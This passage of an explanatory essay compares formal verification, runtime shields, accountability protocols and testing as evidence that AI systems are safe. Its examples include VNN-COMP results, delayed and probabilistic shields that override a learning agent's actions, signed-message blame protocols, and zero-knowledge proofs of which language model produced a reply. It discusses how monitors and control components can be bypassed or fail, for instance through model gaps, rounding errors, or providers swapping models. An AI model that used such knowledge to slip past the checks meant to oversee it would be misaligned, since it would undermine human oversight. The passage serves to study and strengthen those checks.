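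A proof of robustness shows only that the network's answer stays the same for images close to the one checked. That answer could still be wrong, and the network might mistake a cyclist for a litter bin in all of those images. The proof also does not cover the next image the camera takes, unless that image is almost identical. Engineers still have to choose which images to check, as they would for testing, but each proof covers all the images close to the chosen one instead of that image alone.

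### From aircraft networks to the 2025 competition

Some networks have requirements closer to what people usually mean by safety. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers trained neural networks to produce its steering advice from five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One requirement is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. This requirement covers a range of situations that pilots care about, rather than tiny changes to one example.

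In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex. It extends a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLU neurons, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Each network is small, with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The networks became a standard test for verifiers, and by 2026 a commercial toolbox had a tutorial on checking them, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

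The competition in that title, VNN-COMP, has compared neural-network verifiers every year since 2020, and its organisers scheduled the 2026 round for July in Lisbon. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed in the previous round. The tools had to solve problems from 16 main benchmarks and could also attempt nine others, which fewer of the teams had voted for. The networks varied enormously in size:

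| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Main group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | Yes |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to steer | 13,000 | 5 | Yes |
| ViT | Classifying small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | No |
| MetaRoom | Recognising objects indoors | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Yes |
| cGAN | Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Yes |
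| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | No |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main group. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,082, or 42 per cent. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437. The organisers scored each tool relative to the best one on the same benchmark, so the scores don't measure what share of the problems remains unsolved. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues from the winning team, reports that α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The tool combines straight-line bounds like those above with branching, and Kaulen and colleagues find that the best tools are converging on this combination.

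The size of the largest networks in the table makes the field look more advanced than it is. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary, so the space of possibilities is much smaller. Some of the problems for VGGNet16 allow changes to just one pixel. MetaRoom concerns robots whose cameras move, but its problems involve movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and any real robot's camera shakes more than that. Kwiatkowska wants future methods to handle meaningful changes to a scene instead of changes to pixels, and says the use of certification is lagging as models grow more complex.

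The competition also shows why verifiers belong in the trusted base. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, yet three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox gave the most such answers, with 55. It samples a network's inputs and searches near the most extreme results, so its "safe" verdicts are supported by good evidence but not by proof.

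The organisers also found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network's equations may therefore not hold for the same network running on a particular chip. When the organisers rescored the results to accept counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and four other tools had between two and 20. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds.

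### Language models

The closest the competition comes to a chatbot is safeNLP, which uses one set of sentences about whether the user is talking to a robot and another about medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A separate network with 128 hidden neurons then puts the sentence into one of two classes.

Each of the benchmark's 1,080 verification problems starts with a sentence and variants meant to keep its meaning, made by changing characters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. All the versions are converted into numbers, and the smallest possible box is drawn around them. A verifier has 20 seconds to prove that every point in the box belongs to the right class, or to find one that doesn't.

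The proof covers only what happens after the language model has produced its output. If a new phrasing of the question leads to an output outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters to screen what people type before it reaches a larger system. That would be useful, but the proof would cover only the filter, not the larger system's reply.

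The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with today's language models. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Each pixel could change by only 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Large language models have billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as these transformers. Newcomb and Ochoa, in their 2026 review, list language models among the opportunities for future research. None of this work proves anything about what a full-sized language model will write or what an agent running on one will do. Faster verifiers would not be enough, since someone would still have to specify what counts as a harmful reply.

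Supporters of the safety-first view reasonably answer that engineers don't need to verify a huge network if a much smaller component checks each of the network's actions and can stop the dangerous ones.

### Shields and safety games

A shield is a component of this kind. To build one, engineers model the agent and its environment as a two-player safety game. The agent chooses its actions, the environment responds in any way the model allows, and the agent loses if the game reaches an unsafe state.

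In a simple example, a car follows a van on a road divided into cells. The car's speed is between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most one, and then moves at the new speed. Meanwhile the van stays put or moves forward one cell. If the gap between them falls below zero, they have crashed.

An algorithm finds the safe states by working backwards. It starts with every state in which the car and van haven't crashed, and removes those from which the car can't be sure of avoiding a crash at the next step. At speed 2, the car moves forward one cell even if it brakes, so the algorithm removes the state with a gap of 0. At speed 3, the car moves two cells even if it brakes, so the algorithm removes the states with gaps of 0 and 1.

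The algorithm then repeats the search, treating the removed states as unsafe. At speed 3 with a gap of 2, the best the car can do is brake to speed 2, which may leave a gap of 0. The algorithm has already removed that state, so it removes this one too. On the next pass it finds nothing more to remove. The remaining states are:

- any gap at speed 0 or 1
- a gap of at least 1 at speed 2
- a gap of at least 3 at speed 3

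Specialists call this set the winning region. From any state in it, the car has at least one action that keeps it in the region no matter what the van does, so it can stay safe forever. In the earlier example, the car following at 30 metres was already outside such a region when the lead car braked.

The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the car in the winning region and overrides the rest. Suppose the car is moving at speed 2 with a gap of 4, and its neural network outputs the action "accelerate". The move itself would be harmless, since the gap would still be at least 1. But the car would then be at speed 3 and might need a gap of 3, so the shield makes it hold its speed or brake instead.

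The network can be arbitrarily large and opaque, because the calculation does not use its internal workings. Cano Córdoba also proves that a shield built this way interferes as little as any correct shield can.

### When sensors are slow

In the simple game, the shield has up-to-date information, but real sensors and computers take time. Suppose the latest measurement, a speed of 2 and a gap of 4, is one step old, and the car has held its speed since then. The gap is now 2 if the van stayed where it was and 3 if it moved. With a gap of 3, the car could safely hold its speed again, but with a gap of 2, doing so might leave it at speed 2 with no gap, which is outside the winning region. Since either gap is possible, the shield has to make the car brake.

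Cano Córdoba builds shields on this principle. They allow an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the old measurement and the agent's actions since then. Computing them takes much longer as the delay grows, because the number of possible sequences of recent actions grows exponentially.

When several replacement actions are safe, the shield also needs a rule for choosing between them. It can favour states that are many steps from danger or states that would remain safe under the longest delays. Cano Córdoba proves that these two measures can differ by any amount in specially constructed games, but in the experiments the two rules usually led to the same action.

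One of these experiments used a simulated robot that collects treasure in a small grid while a simulated child chases it. Cano Córdoba averaged the results of 100 games of 2,000 steps each. When the shield gave the robot a list of permitted moves to choose from, the robot collected about 50 treasures if its information arrived without delay. With a delay of three steps it collected about 30, and the number of times the shield interfered rose from 117 to 182. A shield that replaced bad moves after the robot had chosen them interfered less, 91 times without a delay and 122 times with the longest one, but the robot also collected less treasure, about 43 and 27 pieces. Enforcing safety therefore makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows as the information gets older.

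A more realistic test used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two cars approached a junction with no traffic lights, and the shield controlled one of them when necessary. Cano Córdoba made that car's standard driving program more reckless. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres up to 100, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20, which gives more than 1.1 million combinations. The model was deliberately designed to overestimate how fast the cars could accelerate and underestimate how hard they could brake.

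Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with a 1.5-second delay. A similar shield for pedestrians at a crosswalk took between 0.8 and 119 seconds to compute. Engineers compute shields in advance, so a few minutes is no obstacle. The shields made the car brake earlier when the delay was longer.

The junction shields prevented a collision in every scenario, over a range of starting positions and speeds. However, the simulated cars sometimes reached states for which the shield had no safe action. This should be impossible inside the winning region, and Cano Córdoba attributes it to rounding errors from the coarse grid of distances and speeds. The proof did not cover these cases, so it does not explain why the cars avoided collisions in them.

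### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that guards against everything a pedestrian could possibly do may hardly let a car move in a busy car park. For such places researchers have developed probabilistic shields, which accept small risks. They replace the opponent in the game with a model in which the environment behaves randomly, and they permit an action *a* if

*P*(safe after *a*) ≥ *λ* × *P*(safe)

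*P*(safe) is the agent's chance of avoiding a crash if it does everything it can from now on to avoid one. *P*(safe after *a*) is its chance if it first takes action *a* and then does everything it can to avoid a crash. The engineer chooses *λ* between 0 and 1. If the car's best chance of staying safe is 90 per cent and *λ* is 0.5, the shield permits any action that leaves at least a 45 per cent chance of staying safe. If *λ* is 1, it permits only the safest actions.

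Cano Córdoba shows that a high *λ* might not keep the overall risk low. To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose a car waiting at a crossing can either give up, with a 1 per cent chance of a crash and no danger afterwards, or edge forward, with a 5 per cent chance of a crash, and face the same choice again if nothing happens. Its best chance of staying safe is 99 per cent, by giving up immediately. If it edges forward once and then gives up, its chance is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. With *λ* at 0.9, the shield requires only 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent, so it permits edging forward.

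The check will also permit the car to edge forward every later time. A car that keeps edging forward has less than an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 attempts without a crash. Each move passes the check because the calculation assumes that the car will be as careful as possible from the next step onwards, which it never is. A guarantee for each action is therefore much weaker than a guarantee for the whole journey, which is what a passenger would want.

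Cano Córdoba tested a probabilistic shield on automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park. The car's controller had learned by trial and error to follow a planned route, and the shield could override the controller's use of the accelerator and brake but not its steering. Cano Córdoba built the model of the car from thousands of short runs of a detailed simulation of a real vehicle. The modelled pedestrians moved at random, children most erratically and older people least.

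The shield checked each nearby pedestrian separately, which kept the model small. In theory, these checks could require the car to accelerate to avoid one person and brake to avoid another, leaving the shield's behaviour undefined. This never happened in the experiments, probably because hard braking is nearly always safe at low speed.

The comparison was with an ordinary automatic emergency brake. Each of 20 scenes lasted 20 seconds and would have ended in a collision without some safety mechanism. The averages were:

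| | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Share of time with emergency braking | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Time to collision at current speed | 4.2 s | 4.4 s | 4.0 s |

The shield seems to have given a smoother ride while keeping about the same distance from pedestrians. But the jerk varied a lot between scenes (its standard deviation was 0.80 with the emergency brake and 0.65 with the shield), so 20 scenes are too few to be confident about the difference. Using both systems together led to more braking than using either alone. Cano Córdoba doesn't report the number of collisions, so the experiment is better evidence about comfort than about safety.

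### What the model leaves out

People who say safety must first be proved or enforced concede that a shield protects only against what its model contains. Cano Córdoba's pedestrian shield for CARLA assumes that nobody moves more than one metre in half a second, or 2 m/s. By the figures in the later car park model, a child would be moving faster than that about four-fifths of the time. If a child ran into the road at 3 m/s, the CARLA shield's guarantee would not apply.

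Cano Córdoba says that the shield's behaviour is undefined when the world doesn't match the model. An engineer could add a sensible fallback, such as braking as hard as possible, but the proof wouldn't cover it. A more pessimistic model would cover more of what might happen, but the car would then brake for dangers that rarely arise. Cano Córdoba thinks this could make people trust the car less, and questions whether shields that guard against every worst case are a workable solution.

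Another option is to keep correcting the model while the system runs. Kwiatkowska describes a robot that plans its way through a crowd using a shield it rebuilds as it goes. A program trained on data predicts where people will walk, and a statistical method estimates how wrong the predictions could be. The robot did better than earlier methods on recordings of real pedestrians. Its guarantee is statistical, so it depends on how accurate these error estimates are in a new crowd.

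Cano Córdoba's driving tests all took place in simulators, and Newcomb and Ochoa find that limited real-world validation is a persistent gap across the field. A simulator is itself a model, so it can reveal mistakes in a simpler model, such as the rounding errors in CARLA, but not things that both models leave out.

This concession matters more as the AI system becomes more general. Engineers know most of what can happen in a car park at walking pace, so a shield there can use a fairly complete model. An agent that sends emails, writes programs and spends money can affect the world in far more ways, and nobody has a model of everything those actions might cause. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, too, a certificate holds only relative to the world model. If that model covers only rainfall, the certificate does not guarantee the safety of people below the dam when a landslide hits the reservoir.

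## The view that accountability comes first

If a landslide flooded the valley below that dam, the certificate would still be mathematically correct, but the people who lived there would want to know who decided that the model needed only rainfall, and whether a geologist had warned the decision-makers about the slope. On the accountability-first view, people should rely on an AI system only if somebody has to answer such questions and can suffer consequences when the answers are bad. Proofs and explanations matter as evidence for the people who ask.

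Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody can trust software because it is not a peer. Trust is a relation between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it in a way that lets others hold its makers to account. Bryson rejects the common objection that machine learning is too complex for this. Banks and governments are full of people who learn and act on their own, and whose brains are far harder to inspect than any program, yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why.

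Bryson therefore wants software companies to record who wrote which code, when and why, which data and libraries they used, and how they tested and monitored the result. A company whose system causes damage should be liable unless it can prove that it took due care, so gaps in the records would count against the company rather than the victim.

As evidence, Bryson says that within a week of every fatal driverless car crash up to 2018, the public knew what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. But the car industry is heavily regulated, as Bryson points out, so the example mostly shows what companies disclose when someone can force them to.

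### Information, debate and judgment

Scholars disagree about what accountability is. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions. Bovens's widely used definition, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, matches the one used so far. It calls the party that must explain itself the actor and the party that judges it the forum, which could be a court, a regulator or the general public.

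Cranefield and Oren's survey divides the process into three phases. In the information phase the actor reports what it did. In the debate phase the forum examines the report and asks for more, and the actor defends itself. In the judgment phase the forum reaches a conclusion and decides what to do about it.

In the case of the car that hit the one in front after letting the gap shrink to 30 metres, the maker would first hand over the log of speeds and distances, along with any safety proof and its assumptions. The investigator might then ask why the planner had let the gap get so short, and the maker might answer that the other car had just cut in. What-if calculations and explanations of the planner are useful here. Finally, a regulator decides whether the answer is good enough and perhaps orders a recall. A formal model can help a great deal with the first two phases, but the last one needs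 somebody with authority.

The survey also traces accountability to two old practices. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year, and an official who lost the vote could be tried and even exiled or put to death. Stewards of estates had to show an auditor accurate books. An auditor applies a clear standard, while citizens in an assembly may disagree about what counts as good conduct. Formal methods suit the auditor's task much better, because verification also requires a clear standard from the start.

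Cranefield and Oren write that judgment can lead to redress (putting the error right), sanctions, compensation and guarantees that the failure won't happen again. A patient whom a program has wrongly refused treatment probably cares most about getting the treatment. Winikoff's requirement of recourse, which later groupings in formal methods dropped, is central here. Accountability also has a drawback, since people who expect to answer for their results become more cautious about change and take fewer risks.

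Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give accounts and demand them from one another. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. Bryson would object that legal deterrence works on people because losing money, liberty or status makes them suffer, and that nobody can build an AI system that can be deterred this way. Treating AI as a legal person would let its owners use it as a shell company to avoid liability. Much of Cranefield and Oren's proposal survives this objection, because an agent can report a failure and receive a better plan without feeling fear, but some person or company would still have to pay for the damage.

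### Blaming the right party

Cryptographers needed a precise account of blame well before AI agents existed, because elections, auctions and contracts often depend on authorities that might cheat. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, supplied a general definition. It applies to a protocol, meaning a set of rules for who sends what to whom, and to a judge, meaning a procedure that examines the evidence and names rule-breakers. The protocol provides accountability for a goal if the judge meets two conditions:

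- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that kept to the protocol.
- Completeness: whenever the goal fails, the judge blames some party.

Each condition is trivial alone. A judge who never blames anyone is fair, and one who always blames everyone is complete.

Suppose a clinic sends blood-pressure readings through a relay company to an AI company, which should answer "high" for any reading above 140 and "low" otherwise. The goal is that the clinic never accepts a wrong answer. The clinic complains that it sent 150 and got "low". The relay company insists it passed on 150, and the AI company insists it received 130.

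A judge who has only these statements cannot be both fair and complete. The relay company may have changed the reading, the AI company may have received 150 and got the answer wrong, or the clinic may have sent 130 and be lying. All three histories leave the same evidence, and no party is guilty in all of them.

Digital signatures solve this. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can check. Under the new rules, the clinic signs each reading together with a fresh request number. The AI company answers only signed readings, and it signs a reply that contains both the clinic's request and the answer. The clinic accepts a reply only if the signature is valid and the request number is the right one. The judge then works from this table:

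| Evidence | Party to blame |
|---|---|
| The AI company signed a wrong answer for the reading in its reply | AI company |
| The AI company signed a reply to a reading that lacks the clinic's signature | AI company |
| The clinic signed two different readings with the same request number | Clinic |

The judge is fair because a party that follows the rules never produces the evidence against it. To see that the judge is also complete, suppose the clinic sent 150 as request number 7 and accepted "low". The reply must contain some reading. If it is 150, the answer is wrong and the AI company is to blame. If it is 130 without the clinic's signature, the AI company is again to blame, because it should have refused to answer. If it is 130 with the clinic's signature, the clinic has signed two readings as request 7. The relay company doesn't appear in the table because it can't forge either signature.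 (All this assumes that nobody has stolen a key.)

A more ambitious goal is for the clinic to get a correct answer within an hour. Signatures can't provide accountability for this goal because they can't prove that somebody failed to send a message. If the clinic reports no reply, the relay company may have lost the request, the AI company may have ignored it, or the clinic may be hiding the reply. Replacing the relay company with a public noticeboard would help, because a request left unanswered there for an hour would show that the AI company was at fault, but the noticeboard would then become part of the trusted base.

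Küsters and colleagues also prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. Roughly, a protocol is verifiable if people can tell that the goal has failed, even if they can't tell who is at fault. An improved version of Bingo Voting, an election protocol, passed an automated check for verifiability but failed the one for accountability, so voters would know that something had gone wrong, but a cheating official might escape blame. When they applied their definition to protocols for voting, auctions and signing contracts, Küsters and colleagues found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice until they repaired it.

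Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, use a stricter definition, in which the judge must identify every party whose departure from the protocol caused the failure. If the relay company secretly keeps copies of the readings, it breaks the rules but doesn't cause a wrong answer, so it shouldn't be blamed for one. The definition therefore depends on a theory of causes. They then translate it into conditions on individual runs, which existing protocol verification tools can check automatically.

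### Deciding what to record

The judge in the clinic example works because the designers knew in advance which messages it would need. For a car, it is less obvious what information a judge would need. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) approach this problem in *Designing Accountable Systems* using structural causal models, which describe a system as a set of variables and give an equation for how each one depends on others.

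Kacianka and Pretschner complain that computer scientists often build something and call it accountability without saying which definition they mean. The choice of definition affects the design. Under the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition, the person in charge has the right to punish an agent for failing to explain itself, separately from any punishment for a bad result. Under Bovens's, the forum judges the conduct itself. Kacianka and Pretschner think computer scientists should leave such disputes to social scientists and be able to implement any of the definitions. They therefore express each one as a pattern of causes and effects and look for that pattern in the model of the system.

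A simple model of a car with a human safety driver might look like this:

objects = *f*(camera image)

warning = *g*(objects)

braking = *h*(warning, driver's attention)

crash = *k*(braking, road conditions)

If engineers disconnected the brake pedal, the driver's attention would no longer appear in the third equation. Nothing the driver did could then affect the crash, so holding the driver accountable for it would make no sense, whatever the employment contract said.

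The model also helps engineers choose what to log. The camera image affects the warning only through the list of objects, so an investigator who wants to know whether the warning software worked needs the list and the warning but not the image. The car could delete its images to protect the privacy of passers-by. But an investigator who suspects the supplier of the image-recognition software needs the images, because a pedestrian the software overlooked won't be on the list. Engineers therefore have to decide who might have to answer for what before they decide what to log, although laws may determine some of what they log.

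### Proving that someone followed a secret rule

In the clinic example, the judge knows the rule and can recompute the answer. But some decision-makers have good reasons to keep their rules secret. If a tax office published how it chooses returns to audit, cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, explains how such an office could prove, without revealing its rule, that it applied the same one to everybody.

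The method relies on a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The office computes a short code from its rule and a secret random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the office can't later pretend that a different rule was in the envelope. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The office publishes the commitment before any tax returns arrive.
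2. It applies the rule to each return.
3. It sends each taxpayer the decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the envelope gives this decision for this return. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
4. The taxpayer checks the proof against the commitment. In a dispute, a court could order the office to open the envelope and let a judge read the rule.

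This prevents an official from changing the rule after seeing an enemy's tax return, but it doesn't make the rule a good one. "Audit everybody whose surname begins with K" would pass every check if the office committed to it in advance. The office could also prove that its rule never uses surnames, but somebody would first have to think to ask for that proof, just as somebody has to think of each property in an ordinary specification.

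Cryptographic proofs don't guarantee that the surrounding protocol assigns blame correctly either. Künnemann and colleagues used their automated method to look for attacks on Kroll's protocol. They proposed two repairs and gave a machine-checked proof that each makes both participants accountable.

### Proving which model replied

A language model is also a secret rule, containing billions of numbers, called weights, that are set in training. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that applies commitment and proof at this scale. A provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches to each reply a zero-knowledge proof that these weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

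Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes several uses for such proofs. Independent evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, customers could find out whether a service swapped in a cheaper model, and regulators could check that a company's chips run only approved models. All of these uses check what the provider did, and without a proof the only evidence is often the provider's own word.

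The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics chip | about 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
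| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Computing time per chip, relative to standard software | about 72 times overall, 94 times under the heaviest load |

According to Constantin, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds at its average rate. But few companies would accept a 72-fold increase in computing costs for every reply.

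The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound (a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing) and that it keeps the weights secret. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that this verifier accepts only statements the theorem covers. The faster C++ verifier has no such proof, although the two agreed on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. People have to read the Lean definitions and compare them with the paper and the code, so the definitions are part of the trusted base.

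Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than many real conversations. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) notes that each proof checks just one token by default. FlashProve also doesn't check random choices between possible next tokens, and a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short.

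The most serious limit for accountability is that FlashProve proves what an integer version of the model would do, while providers normally run models with floating-point numbers. Floating-point rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a chip processes at once. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the integer model's top choice at every token.

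According to figures Solberg cites, the integer version and the original rank different tokens first at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If each token had an independent 8 per cent chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 4,000 attempts. A judge who treated every mismatch as cheating would therefore blame honest providers and violate Küsters and colleagues' fairness condition. FlashProve has a looser setting that tolerates differences, but it gives weaker evidence about where the text came from.

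Providers could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to customers, as Solberg's own system, Sable, does. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But the integer model's top choice differs from the original's at nearly 14 per cent of positions. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes up about 135 MB. About 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

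Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a proof about an integer stand-in is not a proof about the model the customer used. Song's alternative leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and checks randomly chosen steps of the real computation, allowing for rounding. The provider must commit to a record of the whole computation before learning which steps will be checked.

By default, the method is designed to catch providers that get at least half the computation wrong. Each random check then has at least a one-in-two chance of hitting a bad step, so the probability that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a provider made 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that any of them would pass is only about 2⁻⁴¹. The guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats on slightly less than half the computation. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth raises the number of checks in each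 of three groups from 105 to 691. In a lighter configuration, proving a reply from a small model still took about 103 times as long as generating it, and Song suggests proving only 1 per cent of replies.

Whichever system they use, customers need to get the commitment from someone other than the provider, as Ticong explains. Otherwise a provider could commit to a cheap model, call it the expensive one and produce valid proofs. A valid proof also doesn't mean that the reply was true or harmless. If a clinic got bad medical advice, the proof would establish which model gave it, but not whether anyone should have used that model for that purpose.

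### Tracing what agents do

An AI agent that sends emails and runs code may use one company's model, add-on "skills" by several other authors, and a platform run by someone else. Even if each part passes its own safety review, the combination can still do something illegal. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that such agents need a continuous record that connects every step to a component and every component to the party behind it. They want the record to be available while the agent is running, so that someone can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible.

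They define a party's causal contribution as

*κ* = *P*(harm) − *P*(harm without that party's decisions)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to *κ* if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The test is what a well-informed party in the same role would have anticipated, so a company can't escape responsibility by avoiding safety checks. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as regulators and certifiers, that could have closed the gap and didn't.

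Suppose an agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, and the probability of this leak was 0.8 given the recorded course of events. It would have been 0.2 without the skill author's decisions and 0.5 without the platform's. The contributions are the differences, 0.6 and 0.3, so if both parties could have foreseen the leak, the author bears twice as much responsibility as the platform. But the definition fixes only this ratio. The shares could be 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 for institutions, or 0.4 and 0.2, with 0.4 for institutions. Someone still has to decide how much responsibility institutions such as the regulator bear. The probabilities are also hard to obtain, and Hu and colleagues treat *κ* as an ideal that investigators can approximate from logs and by replaying events with one part changed.

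Even a perfect record of what an AI agent did is of little use to a victim who can't find out who owns the agent. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract, the victim has a remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person or company. Publicly monitoring agents or rating their reputations doesn't make this possible, and preventing harm doesn't remove the need for it, because some harm gets past every safeguard. This is a good reply to the safety-first view, though it works less well for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

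He and colleagues helped to build a national identity system for AI agents in China, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The system divides the information needed to trace an agent to its owner between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's identity but not which agents belong to that person. The State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know whose pseudonym it is. Online platforms and other businesses have neither part. A legal authority has to compel both bodies before it can trace an agent.

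The designers acknowledge that this barrier is organisational, not cryptographic. A state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone, so the protection depends on the courts. The registered owner may also be a front for the person who really controls the agent. Requiring agents to identify themselves for every action, rather than once per session, gives victims better evidence but also makes the agents easier to track. He and colleagues wrote before the launch and report no results from actual use.

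### When nobody has to answer

Küsters and colleagues' definition stops once a party has been blamed. In the clinic example, the judge could correctly blame the AI company, but nothing would follow if the contract excluded liability and no regulator had power over the company. In *AUC*, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) describe accountability in security as obtaining undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour, which gives people an incentive to behave honestly. That incentive exists only if somebody will act on the proof. In Kroll's later handbook chapter, *Accountability in Computer Systems*, the people who create, operate and control a system have to answer for its outcomes.

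A record may also be useless because the forum can't understand it. Kacianka and Pretschner cite earlier research that found transparency alone isn't enough for accountability, partly for this reason. A patient's family would learn little from an 18.78 MB file of cryptographic proof unless an expert they trusted could explain what it covered.

Signed records do make it harder to deny what happened. Without signatures, the clinic's complaint would end in three contradictory statements, and even a determined regulator might have to give up. The records help substantially where a regulator or court is willing to act, but formal methods can't create that willingness.

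Salehi Fathabadi (2026) warns in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* of "certification theatre", in which systems satisfy formal requirements without addressing what affected people care about. The proposed alternative is participatory verification, in which those people take part in workshops to identify what they value, and engineers turn the results into formal constraints. The participants then check the translation and challenge the assumptions behind the proof.

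The pedestrian shield's assumption that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s is a good one to discuss at such a workshop. An engineer may consider the limit a reasonable simplification, but a parent from the school next to the crossing would probably object at once.

The proposal includes an illustrative example about coordinating self-driving vehicles, but nobody has implemented or tested it yet. One sample specification requires a "comprehensible" explanation for every routing decision. No verifier can check this until someone defines "comprehensible", which would probably require testing explanations on people. Salehi Fathabadi also acknowledges that a workshop involves a few representatives, while a traffic system affects millions of people who may want incompatible things. Unless the participants can delay or block the system, the engineers can listen to the parent and still keep the limit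 at 2 m/s.

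## The view that testing will remain the main evidence

The quickest way to settle the parent's objection would be to pull a child-sized dummy across the road at 3 m/s and see whether the car stops. People who expect testing to remain the main evidence think that most knowledge about AI systems will keep coming from trials like this one. The trial uses the real car, brakes and sensors, and nobody has to define a child in logic first. Sceptics of formal methods can accept that the proofs are correct, but they think proofs answer much narrower questions than the public supposes and leave out most of what could go wrong with an AI system.

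### The dispute over program proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would not make programs as trustworthy as theorems. Published mathematical proofs leave out many steps, and quite a few turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians trust a result once colleagues have read the proof, taught it, simplified it and used it in their own work, because this tends to expose mistakes. They said that proofs of program correctness don't get this scrutiny because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

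De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a program starts from what somebody wants, which is informal, while a specification is formal, and no proof can cover the step from one to the other. Proof checkers can now check millions of lines of proof that people would find too dull to read, but they don't help with that step.

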